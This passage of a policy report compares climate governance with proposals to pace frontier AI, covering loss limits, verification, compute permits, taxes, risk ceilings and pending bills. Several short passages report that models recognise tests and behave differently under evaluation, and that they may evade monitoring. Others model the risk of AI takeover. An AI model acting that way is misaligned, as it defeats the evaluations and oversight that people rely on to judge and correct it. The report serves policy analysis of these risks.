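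Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At that point models should also be harder to audit and better at recognising tests, the same problem regulators faced with Volkswagen's software. Companies would therefore commit not to cross a shared limit until they reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's method of reading the reasoning that models write out as they work.

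Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 70 on the same passage. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would do it. Companies would also need a common test text that none of their models had seen in training, whereas OpenAI measured its models on its own private code.

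On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised deeper problems with it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. These figures appear in a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

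Kaplan also thinks companies could easily evade a limit by changing their training in a way that worsens the loss but not the model. Companies that obeyed it would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make a model behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies could also find better training methods while the limit was in force, and progress might then jump once it ended.

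Past models suggest how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely differ in perplexity, despite almost three years of rapid progress between them. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied models whose weights anyone can download and found that capabilities at a fixed perplexity grew 52% as fast as those of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, and a cap would push companies towards methods it doesn't restrict.

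Kaplan would therefore also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This would be harder to game than a single number, but negotiators would have to decide what to do when the measures conflicted. Governments face a similar problem with methane and CO2, but they can use physics to calculate how much CO2 would cause the same warming as a given amount of methane.

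AI also has no equivalent of the 0.45°C figure. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Companies could agree on a limit of 0.70 and keep to it without knowing whether the danger begins at 0.75 or 0.60. In the threshold experiments, this kind of uncertainty was enough to make cooperation collapse.

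### Checking what other countries do

A government can measure its own emissions or compute accurately and still lie about them. Verification means finding out whether others have done what they promised. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, notes that whether an AI agreement is politically feasible can depend on verification. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what countries might want to check about one another, including the amount of compute, the details of a training run, the results of safety tests and the uses of a finished model.

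Countries calculate their CO2 emissions from fossil fuels mainly from the amount of fuel they burn. A tonne of typical coal releases about 2.4 tonnes of CO2, so the amount of coal a country burns gives a close estimate of its emissions from coal. Other countries can compare the reported amount of coal with trade records, and the concentration of CO2 in the air provides a rough check on the world total.

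Even so, the errors can be large. In 2015 China raised its figures for past coal use by as much as 17% in some years. The same year Zhu Liu and colleagues found that Chinese coal contained much less carbon than the standard figures indicated, so some international estimates of the country's emissions had been about 14% too high. Methane leaks and deforestation are even harder to estimate. Climate policy has managed with these errors because small amounts of cheating add very little warming. A country that secretly emitted a billion tonnes of CO2, more than most countries emit in a year, would add less than 0.0005°C.

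Inspectors can estimate compute in a similar way, from chips and electricity. If a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% of capacity for 90 days, it performs about 3 × 10^26 operations. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, it draws 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a satellite or a power company.

Coal releases the same CO2 whether it heats homes or makes steel, whereas 90 days of computing could produce a dangerous new model or a billion answers to customers. Chips and power limit what a country can train, but finding out what it did train requires access to the chips, the records or the staff. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification that combine security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and human sources such as whistleblowers.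 Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of this technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also from 2025, assumes that the major powers badly want an agreement and examines how they could verify compliance.

### How growth in compute erodes an agreement

Verification also has to be fast enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause between a leading country and one six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research, while their stock of chips doubles every six months. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have far more chips. The visible gap between the countries stays the same throughout.

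Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if the other side finds out in time, both go back to racing and it gets 1.0. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if the chance p of timely detection satisfies

$$2.5 \ge 3.2(1-p) + 1.0p$$

which means that p must be at least 32%. Monitoring therefore doesn't have to be nearly perfect to deter cheating, although a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

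As the time available for detection shrinks, a 32% chance of detection requires more intensive monitoring. Each country will pay for monitoring only up to its gain from the agreement, which is 1.5 (2.5 minus 1.0). In Gan's example, the cost reaches that limit in month 18.9 of the pause, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
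|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The other side needs two months to restart its own work | 10.9 |
| Follower also matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the months are not forecasts. The example also assumes that even a temporary lead is worth cheating for. With Gan's numbers, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists.

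The general result depends much less on those numbers. If chips accumulate during a pause, cheating gets faster and monitoring has to improve to keep up. Climate treaties do not have this problem, because a country that has closed its coal plants does not get faster at reopening them every year. An AI agreement that also limited new chips would slow the increase in cheating speed. It would also matter how evenly matched the countries were. From the first day, a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for the agreement to start unless monitoring cost less.

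### How the IPCC reaches agreement

The IPCC has 195 member governments, which decide what each report should cover and nominate experts to write it. The authors are unpaid and work in three groups, which assess published research on the physical science, the effects of warming, and ways to limit it. Other experts comment on a first draft, and both experts and governments comment on a second. The 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors, cited over 14,000 works and received about 78,000 comments.

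Governments then approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors attend and can reject wording that contradicts their findings. Governments find it hard to dispute a summary they have approved, but the approval process also lets them remove material they dislike. In 2014 they cut charts of emissions by countries' income level from one summary, though the charts stayed in the full report. A complete cycle of reports takes five to seven years.

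The 1990 assessment helped start the negotiations that produced the climate convention. A 2018 special report found that holding warming to 1.5°C would require net zero CO2 emissions around 2050, and many governments and companies then adopted that date as a target. But yearly fossil emissions are about two-thirds higher than in 1990. Despite agreement on the science, oil exporters blocked a text on fossil fuels at Antalya, and the Trump administration decided in January 2026 to withdraw the United States from the panel.

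### The AI panels

Two scientific efforts on AI are modelled partly on the IPCC. Countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, though the United States voted against.

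| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Hundreds of authors per cycle | About 100, with advisers from some 30 countries | 40, at most two from any country |
| Who controls the text | Authors, but governments approve the summary | The experts | The experts |
| Frequency | Every five to seven years | About yearly, with short updates | Yearly |

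The safety report's second edition, published in February 2026, found that AI capabilities were still improving quickly but unevenly, and that testing before release had become less reliable because some models can distinguish tests from real use. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which risk acting too early on weak evidence or too late if they wait for strong evidence.

An authoritative panel could give governments the same starting point. Small countries that cannot test frontier models themselves would have a more reliable source than the companies' word. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which includes a study of the IPCC by the climate researchers Diana Liverman and Youba Sokona, lists building scientific consensus as one of four international functions that AI needs. Microsoft concludes that identifying the necessary functions matters more than choosing an existing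 institution to copy.

One objection to an IPCC-style panel for AI is that there is no settled science to summarise. Climate science was also less settled in 1990 than people now remember. The IPCC's first report said that it would probably take another decade or more to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally. A panel can still usefully report what experts disagree about and what evidence would change their minds. But AI researchers disagree about whether the worst outcomes are possible at all, whereas nobody in 1990 seriously doubted that CO2 traps heat. A panel that had to reach consensus might say very little about those outcomes.

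The IPCC's six-year cycle would be too slow for AI. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double twenty times in one cycle. The AI panels avoid much of this delay by reporting yearly and not asking governments to approve each line. But governments can more easily ignore findings they never agreed to.

Access to evidence is the hardest problem to fix by redesigning the panel. Climate scientists can read one another's papers and take their own measurements, but much of the best evidence about frontier AI belongs to the companies that build it. In November METR published a study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, but the public version was heavily redacted. Pachocki and Kaplan chose to release their loss curves, and their companies can stop releasing them when the figures become awkward or too useful to rivals. Amodei's proposal to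 place outside evaluators in each company would help a scientific panel only if those evaluators were free to share what they found.

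## Taxes, caps and tradable permits

A government that can measure a harmful activity can charge for it or limit it. A *corrective tax* makes whoever causes an externality pay for the harm to other people. If a tonne of CO2 does €50 of harm, a tax of €50 a tonne gives a factory a reason to make every emissions cut that costs less than €50 a tonne. A *cap* is a legal limit on total emissions. A *tradable permit* is the right to emit one unit under a cap, which its owner can use or sell.

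Trading makes a cap cheaper to meet. Suppose two factories must each cut 10 tonnes, and cuts cost €20 a tonne at the first and €80 at the second. Without trading, they spend €1,000 in total. If the first factory makes all 20 tonnes of cuts, it spends €400 and can sell its ten spare permits to the second for between €20 and €80 each. Emissions fall by the same amount, and both factories save money.

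### Price or quantity

A tax fixes the price of emissions but leaves the total uncertain, while a cap fixes the total but leaves the price uncertain. This difference matters because governments have to guess what cuts will cost. If they knew exactly, they could set either a tax or a cap to produce the same emissions. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a cap is better if harm rises steeply once emissions pass some point, and a tax is better if the cost of compliance rises steeply.

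For example, a government expects the best cut in emissions to be 100 million tonnes, because the last tonne cut would cost €100 and prevent €100 of harm. It can require that cut or set a tax of €100 a tonne. Every tonne then turns out to cost €20 more to cut than expected. In both cases below, the best cut is really 96 million tonnes, and the loss is the net benefit society misses by cutting a different amount.

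| | Harm rises steeply | Compliance cost rises steeply |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in harm per tonne for each million tonnes not cut | €4 | €1 |
| Rise in cost per tonne for each further million tonnes cut | €1 | €4 |
| Cut under the cap | 100 million tonnes | 100 million tonnes |
| Loss from the cap | €40 million | €40 million |
| Cut under the tax | 80 million tonnes | 95 million tonnes |
| Loss from the tax | €640 million | €2.5 million |

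Weitzman's general formula for the average advantage of a tax over a cap is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(c-b)}{2c^2}$$

Here b is the steepness of the harm, c is the steepness of the compliance cost, and σ² is the variance of the government's error about costs. The cap does better than the tax whenever b is larger than c.

CO2 is closer to the second case. One year's emissions add little to a stock that has built up over centuries, so the last tonne of the year does about as much harm as the first. In 2002 the economist William Pizer estimated that the best carbon tax would produce roughly five times the net gain of the best cap. The EU chose a cap anyway, partly because a tax, unlike a carbon market, needed every member government's agreement.

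Weitzman's rule would seem to favour a cap if AI would suddenly escape human control at a known level of capability. Nobody knows that level, and if it could equally well be anywhere in a wide range, each further step in capability adds about the same expected harm and the rule no longer favours a cap. The race between developers is a better argument for one. In Weitzman's model, a company that pays the tax instead of cutting has high costs, and society gains by letting it carry on. But an AI company might pay just to beat its rivals, and much of its gain would then come at their expense.

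### The EU carbon market

The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005. The market now covers power stations, heavy industry, shipping and flights within Europe, which together produce about 40% of the EU's emissions.

Governments set the first caps before they had verified emissions figures for each plant, and gave nearly all the permits away. When the first verified figures came out in April 2006, it became clear that companies had more permits than they needed, and the price fell by more than half from about €30 within weeks. It was close to zero in 2007, because companies could not save those permits for the next period. The 2008 recession then cut industrial output, and companies could also use cheap credits from projects abroad. By 2013 the surplus had reached about 2 billion permits, roughly a year's worth, and a permit cost less than €5.

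From 2014 governments postponed the sale of 900 million permits, and in 2019 they opened a reserve that automatically takes surplus permits off the market. They also raised the yearly reduction in the cap from 1.74% of a fixed baseline to 4.3% by 2024. The price passed €100 in February 2023.

Emissions under the scheme have fallen by roughly 47%, as Christoph reports in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026). The market probably caused less than half of that fall. The recession and subsidies for wind and solar power also cut emissions. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the market reduced the EU's total emissions by 3.8% between 2008 and 2016. In 2023 Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared plants in the market with similar plants outside it and found a reduction of about 10% between 2005 and 2012. Both studies cover years when permits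 were cheap, so the market may have cut emissions by more since then.

This record supports measuring an activity before capping it. It also shows that repairs can be slow, since thirteen years passed between the first price crash and the reserve. A cap on AI compute would need much faster correction, because at the present pace of improvement in training methods, a government would have to lower the cap by about 71% every year just to keep capability constant.

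### Permits for compute

Christoph proposes a similar market for AI. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute available for them, and require developers to hold permits. Independent evaluators would assign each developer a risk multiplier. For a run of 10^26 operations, a developer with a multiplier of 0.5 would need permits for half that amount, while a careless developer with a multiplier of 2 would need permits for twice that amount. Developers would save money by improving their safeguards. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating.

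Christoph compares this to banking, where regulators require more capital against riskier assets. But before the 2008 financial crisis, banks needed little capital against highly rated mortgage securities, and they bought many that later failed. A compute market would also have few traders. Thousands of plants take part in the EU market, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. A rich one could buy permits just to keep them from its rivals.

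Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, instead want AI companies to use less computing to run their models, so that emissions fall and universities and small companies can compete. They calculate that answering ChatGPT's queries takes at least 120,000 advanced chips, at a cost of $3.6 billion. Under their system, companies could earn money by being efficient. They cite DeepSeek as evidence that pressure works, because it developed cheaper methods after the United States restricted its access to chips.

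Such efficiency would weaken a cap meant to prevent catastrophe, because developers could build more capable systems with the compute they were allowed. More competitors could also speed up the race, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Bornstein and Bedi reply that concentration is itself dangerous, since a few companies could end up with unchecked power. A government may reasonably worry about both dangers, but a single permit market is unlikely to reduce both.

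How permits are handed out would also affect who leads in AI. Under *grandfathering*, each company gets permits for a fixed share of its past emissions, which for AI would favour whoever has already used the most compute. Under *benchmarking*, a company's permits depend on its output and an efficiency standard. This works for steel, which is measured in tonnes, but AI output has no comparable unit. Auctions avoid both problems, and Christoph would spend the proceeds on auditing and testing in countries that lack them.

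### Taxes on AI

A tax would be easier to run than a market, partly because tax authorities already have auditors. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to share its costs and gains more fairly, and to pay for regulators. A tax also has an advantage in the United States, because Congress can pass it through the budget process with a simple majority, whereas most other laws need 60 votes in the Senate. Virginia lawmakers have already approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

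Faivre and Cen acknowledge that companies may move to avoid a tax, and that a tax may not suit harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The token tax that Raimi suggested makes more sense as a way to raise money than as protection against catastrophe. If it applies only to text that companies sell to customers, it leaves out the models they run internally to develop more powerful AI. Companies would then have a reason to shift compute from customers to research, which could speed up the race.

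Bornstein and Bedi also mention a refundable deposit, like the one on a bottle. A company would pay it before developing a model and get it back with interest if the model caused no safety problems within a set time. The charge would then depend on actual harm, but a company could not afford a deposit large enough to cover a catastrophe.

### Equal compute, unequal harm

The main objection to borrowing from carbon markets is that the harm from compute depends on how it is used, while a tonne of CO2 does the same harm whoever emits it. A government can therefore let companies trade carbon permits without caring who ends up with them. With compute, one company might use 10^26 operations to answer questions about cooking, and another might use as many to train a model that can design a virus. Trading could add to the danger, because the highest bidder for permits may be the developer in the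 greatest hurry. Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and presents permits as one layer of regulation among several.

Risk multipliers adjust for differences between developers, but someone has to judge how dangerous each developer is. Christoph favours compute partly because regulators can count it without subjective judgements, which the multipliers reintroduce.

A government could instead limit what companies use compute for. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, with an independent auditor checking them. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on research that improves capabilities and 19% on serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion",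 in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the time to prepare stronger measures.

A cap on the share of compute does not limit the amount. If a company's compute doubles every six months, 15% of it will match 64% of the starting amount after about a year. China's carbon market has a similar weakness, because it has mainly limited emissions per unit of output, so total emissions can still grow with production.

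Auditors would also have to tell safety research from capabilities research, and the two often overlap. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests getting around this by requiring companies to devote a minimum share of compute, perhaps 25%, to safety work and to publish nearly all the code and results. A company would gain little from secretly using that compute to improve its models, because the work would soon be public.

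Christoph also argues that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". This is a good defence of carbon prices, since a company that avoids them by burning less coal does no harm. It is less convincing for AI, where a company might respond to a limit on compute by switching to training methods that use less compute but that nobody understands as well. Kaplan raised the same worry about limits on perplexity.

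### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

Lifland and colleagues would ideally regulate the risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate how much danger each company creates, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% existential risk per month. Gan examines whether a government could promise to keep risk under such a ceiling while delaying each level of capability by no more than 12 months compared with full-speed development. Without the limit on delay, a rival might overtake.

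In Gan's model, the rate of danger per month is

$$\lambda = [h(F) + k(F)\dot F]\,e^{-S}$$

F is the capability of the best model and Ḟ is how fast it improves. The term h(F) is the danger of operating a model that capable, and k(F) is the danger of each step to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the danger halves whenever S grows by about 0.69.

Slowing down reduces the danger from new steps but not the danger of operating the final model. Only safety knowledge can bring the operating danger below the ceiling. Gan's scenario requires a 57-fold reduction, or 5.8 halvings. If a company puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so it needs about 17 of its 30 months. If the research is half as productive, it needs about 34 months, more than it has.

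A government that does not know how productive safety research is can therefore fix the risk or the delay, but not both. Gan compares this with Weitzman's choice between price and quantity. One version of the risk ceiling causes a delay of 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Rules that fix how companies divide their compute keep the dates the same but let the risk vary. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that slows development throughout the period actually raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are in use for longer.

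Gan finds a plan that keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. The company puts all its compute into safety for a year. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then develop AI at the original speed with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. At 69% productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

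Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. This includes 30 months in which they get nothing, but the percentage is fairly small because services become far more valuable later on. Few AI companies could survive those months without public money. If the government can rule out any productivity below the assumed level, it can use a plan that starts with 7.5 months of safety research and reduces the loss to 4.1%, again with an 8% risk.

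The ceiling alone limits risk much less than these results suggest. It allows a risk of catastrophe of about 4.9% a month across three companies, which would add up to 77% over 30 months if the risk stayed at the limit throughout. The plan's total risk is lower because the monthly risk reaches the ceiling only at the end.

All of this depends on the judgements of one group, the AI Futures Project, to which Lifland and colleagues belong. Like Gan's model of the race, this one takes its starting risk, speed and allowable delay of one year from the group. Its assumed productivity is based on the group's view that a system of outside risk assessments would lower the risk to about 40%. Other estimates of the danger are much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10% for comparable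 outcomes.

The deadline is also open to dispute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a lead of a few months. If that advantage allowed a two-year delay, the minimum productivity any plan needs would fall from 57% of the assumed level to about 41%. But nobody can yet measure a monthly risk of catastrophe, so assessors would have to enforce the ceiling using judgements much like those behind the model.

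### Bills to limit how fast AI improves

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing AI means in practice, and warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version if nobody develops a good one. Within three weeks, American lawmakers had proposed two versions, both of which limit quantities instead of charging a price.

The SAFE AI Act is a draft federal bill from two Democrats and a Republican. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November that promised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and left states free to pass stronger laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The later draft goes further and would let the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities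 or on inputs" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Two rival bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks AI can finish would grow about 32-fold in that time.

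California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on 8 December. From April 2027 it would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research. It would also make them wait a set period before using a new model to help develop the next one. The bill does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill and have advised one of its sponsoring organisations, but their *Analyzing SB 27* describes several ways around it. Each developer could choose how to count its operations, and independent checks on the figures would begin only in October 2028. Both limits also exempt models trained with less than 10^25 operations. Because training methods have improved so much, a new model below that threshold can probably outperform the larger, months-old models the waiting period would allow, so companies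 could use small models to automate their research. Lifland and colleagues want legislators to remove or revise the exemption.

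## How solar power and batteries became cheap

Companies look for ways around taxes and caps because the activity they restrict is still profitable. A cheap substitute removes much of that incentive. If a power company can get electricity for less from a solar farm than from a new coal plant, it has a reason to choose solar even without a carbon price. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became cheap substitutes within a few decades. Whether safer AI could do the same depends on what made these technologies cheap.

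### The experience curve

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time total output doubled. Economists later found similar patterns in many other products. They call this the *experience curve*, or Wright's law:

$$C = C_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-b}$$

C is the cost of one unit once producers have made x units in total, and C₀ is the cost when they had made x₀. A larger b means cost falls faster. The *learning rate*, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative output, is $1 - 2^{-b}$.

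At a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32. A panel that costs $100 at the start costs $80 after one doubling of cumulative output, $64 after two and about $11 after ten, when cumulative output is 1,024 times its original level. Halving the cost always takes about 8.6 times the cumulative output, whatever the starting point. One small factory can take the total from 1 megawatt of panels to 8.6, but going from 100,000 megawatts to 860,000 takes a worldwide industry. Each panel bought early therefore lowers costs far more than one bought later, although early buyers also pay the highest prices.

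Costs might instead fall by a steady percentage each year, however much is produced. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) applied this rule to 53 technologies. When output grows steadily, the rule is hard to distinguish from the experience curve. According to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022), solar energy production grew by an average of 44% a year for thirty years. At that pace cumulative output doubles every 1.9 years, so a 20% learning rate cuts costs by about 11% a year. If growth slowed to 10% a year, the experience curve would predict a fall of only 3% a year, while the time-based rule would still predict 11%. Few technologies have provided such a clear test of the two rules, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that their forecasting errors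 are highly correlated.

Economies of scale depend on the size of a factory, not on the industry's cumulative output. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) uses a cost model in which a factory ten times as large spends 46% less per panel on labour, electricity and equipment. A newcomer with enough money can get that saving from its first day. A research breakthrough can also cut costs before anyone has sold a unit. The experience curve does not separate these causes, since factories and research budgets usually grow along with output.

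### The record to 2026

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) publishes the average cost of electricity from new plants over their lifetime, including construction and financing. The table shows the latest figures, from *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026).

| | Cost in 2025 | Change since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | $44 per megawatt-hour | −89% |
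| Onshore wind | $33 per megawatt-hour | −71% |
| Offshore wind | $78 per megawatt-hour | −63% |
| Large battery that can run for four hours | $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage | about −95% |

More than 90% of the large renewable projects completed in 2025 supply power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil fuel plant would have. China built most of the new capacity, and its projects lower the global average costs considerably. Outside China, solar power costs an average of $55 per megawatt-hour and onshore wind $51.

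The solar figure also leaves out the cost of supplying power at night. At good sites, electricity from solar farms with enough batteries to be 95% reliable costs $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour. Electricity from new gas plants costs more than that in Germany and Japan, where it is approaching $100, but less in the United States, where gas is cheap and the cost is about $53.

Solar power cost the same in 2025 as in 2024. Building a solar farm became about 6% cheaper, but higher financing costs and slightly lower output per panel cancelled the saving. Dardour and colleagues expect construction costs to fall by about another 40% for solar and 20% for onshore wind by 2035, much more slowly than they have fallen since 2010.

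The average price of battery packs, mostly for electric cars, fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF. In 2026 it rose to $117, only the second yearly rise since 2010. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 price as $111, probably because BloombergNEF adjusts past prices for inflation. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, attributes the rise to demand for grid storage, American tariffs and Chinese tax changes. Packs cost $145 in North America and $88 in China. BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again, but more slowly than before.

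The battery figures are prices, which can diverge from production costs for years. Solar panel prices fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese manufacturers had built too many factories and were selling at almost no profit. An experience curve fitted to those years will wrongly attribute some of the price drop caused by oversupply to learning.

### What the forecasters missed

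Official forecasts of the cost of solar power were repeatedly too high. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from nine teams whose models combine energy, the economy and the climate. The IPCC's reports draw on models of this kind. On average, the teams projected that the cost of building solar power systems would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and every projection was below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost about $77 in 2020 under the average projection and at least $54 under the most optimistic, but it actually cost about $20.

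Many of these models included an experience curve, but the modellers overrode it with minimum costs and limits on how fast solar power could spread. They did this because a model in which solar power becomes cheap may otherwise project impossibly fast construction. But actual costs repeatedly fell below these minimums, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence for the minimums. A simple forecast made with Wright's law and published in 2010 came much closer to the 2020 cost than any of the official projections.

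Way and colleagues based their own forecasts on a version of Wright's law that gives a margin of error. Farmer, Lafond and other researchers had tested this method with about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, each using only the cost data available at the time. For forecasts up to twenty years ahead, the errors were about as large as the method predicted. This is good evidence for the method, but each forecast used the amount that people later produced, which a forecaster in 2010 would have had to guess. Official forecasts also underestimated how much solar power people would build.

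### Where the savings came from

The experience curve describes how fast solar panels became cheaper, but not why. To find the causes, Kavlak and colleagues broke the cost of a panel into parts. In 2015 dollars, panels cost $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012. A typical panel turned 8% of sunlight into electricity in 1980 and about 15% in 2012. This improvement in efficiency accounts for 23% of the savings, because a panel that produces more power spreads the cost of its glass, silicon and labour over more watts. Cheaper materials other than silicon account for 21%, cheaper silicon for 16% and using less silicon for 14%. The rest came from larger silicon wafers, bigger factories and fewer faulty panels.

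The team then asked what kind of activity produced each improvement. It credited research with 59% of the savings, economies of scale with 22% and learning by doing with only 7%. Learning by doing means the small improvements that workers and managers find through routine production, which is what "experience" most naturally suggests. Economies of scale contributed 8% of the savings before 2001 and 36% afterwards, as a typical factory's annual output grew from 13 to 1,000 megawatts of panels.

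These shares depend on the cost model. In an earlier breakdown, the energy researcher Gregory Nemet attributed 46% of the savings before 2001 to bigger factories, partly because he assumed that all of a panel's costs fall as factories grow. Kavlak and colleagues excluded material costs from that assumption.

Kavlak and colleagues also estimate that policies to increase sales, such as guaranteed prices for solar power, produced about 60% of the savings. This figure combines the savings from economies of scale, learning by doing and half of all research, because they assume that companies did half the research and did it because the market was growing. If company research achieved nothing, the share falls to roughly a third. Both figures include the whole effect of market growth, even the part that came from early customers who bought panels without subsidies, for example to power remote telephone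 relays.

Green (2019) objects in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* that the method overlooks chance meetings of people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. Green is well placed to know because one of his doctoral students in Australia, Shi Zhengrong, later founded Suntech, one of China's first large solar manufacturers.

### Four countries and one large bill

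Nemet's 2019 book *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* describes how different countries advanced solar power in turn. Bell Labs in the United States demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. The space programme bought cells when almost nobody else could afford them, and after the 1973 oil crisis the federal government paid for research and bought panels for testing. It cut this support sharply in the 1980s. Japanese electronics companies kept the industry going by putting small cells in calculators, and from 1994 Japan's government subsidised panels on roofs.

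Germany then created a mass market. A law passed in 2000 required grid companies to buy solar power at a fixed price for twenty years. The first price was about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what households then paid for electricity. Owners could borrow against this guaranteed income. The price guaranteed to new installations fell over time, so manufacturers had to keep cutting costs. Chinese entrepreneurs bought Western equipment, hired or trained engineers who had studied abroad, and built large factories that at first sold mostly to Europe.

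German electricity customers paid for the guarantee through their bills. In 2009 Manuel Frondel and colleagues at RWI, a German research institute, estimated that solar panels installed between 2000 and 2008 would cost customers about €35 billion more than the electricity was worth. They estimated that avoiding a tonne of CO2 this way cost about €700, when an EU carbon market permit to emit a tonne cost less than €30. The surcharge for all renewable power, including wind, peaked in 2017 at 6.88 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about €240 a year for a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours.

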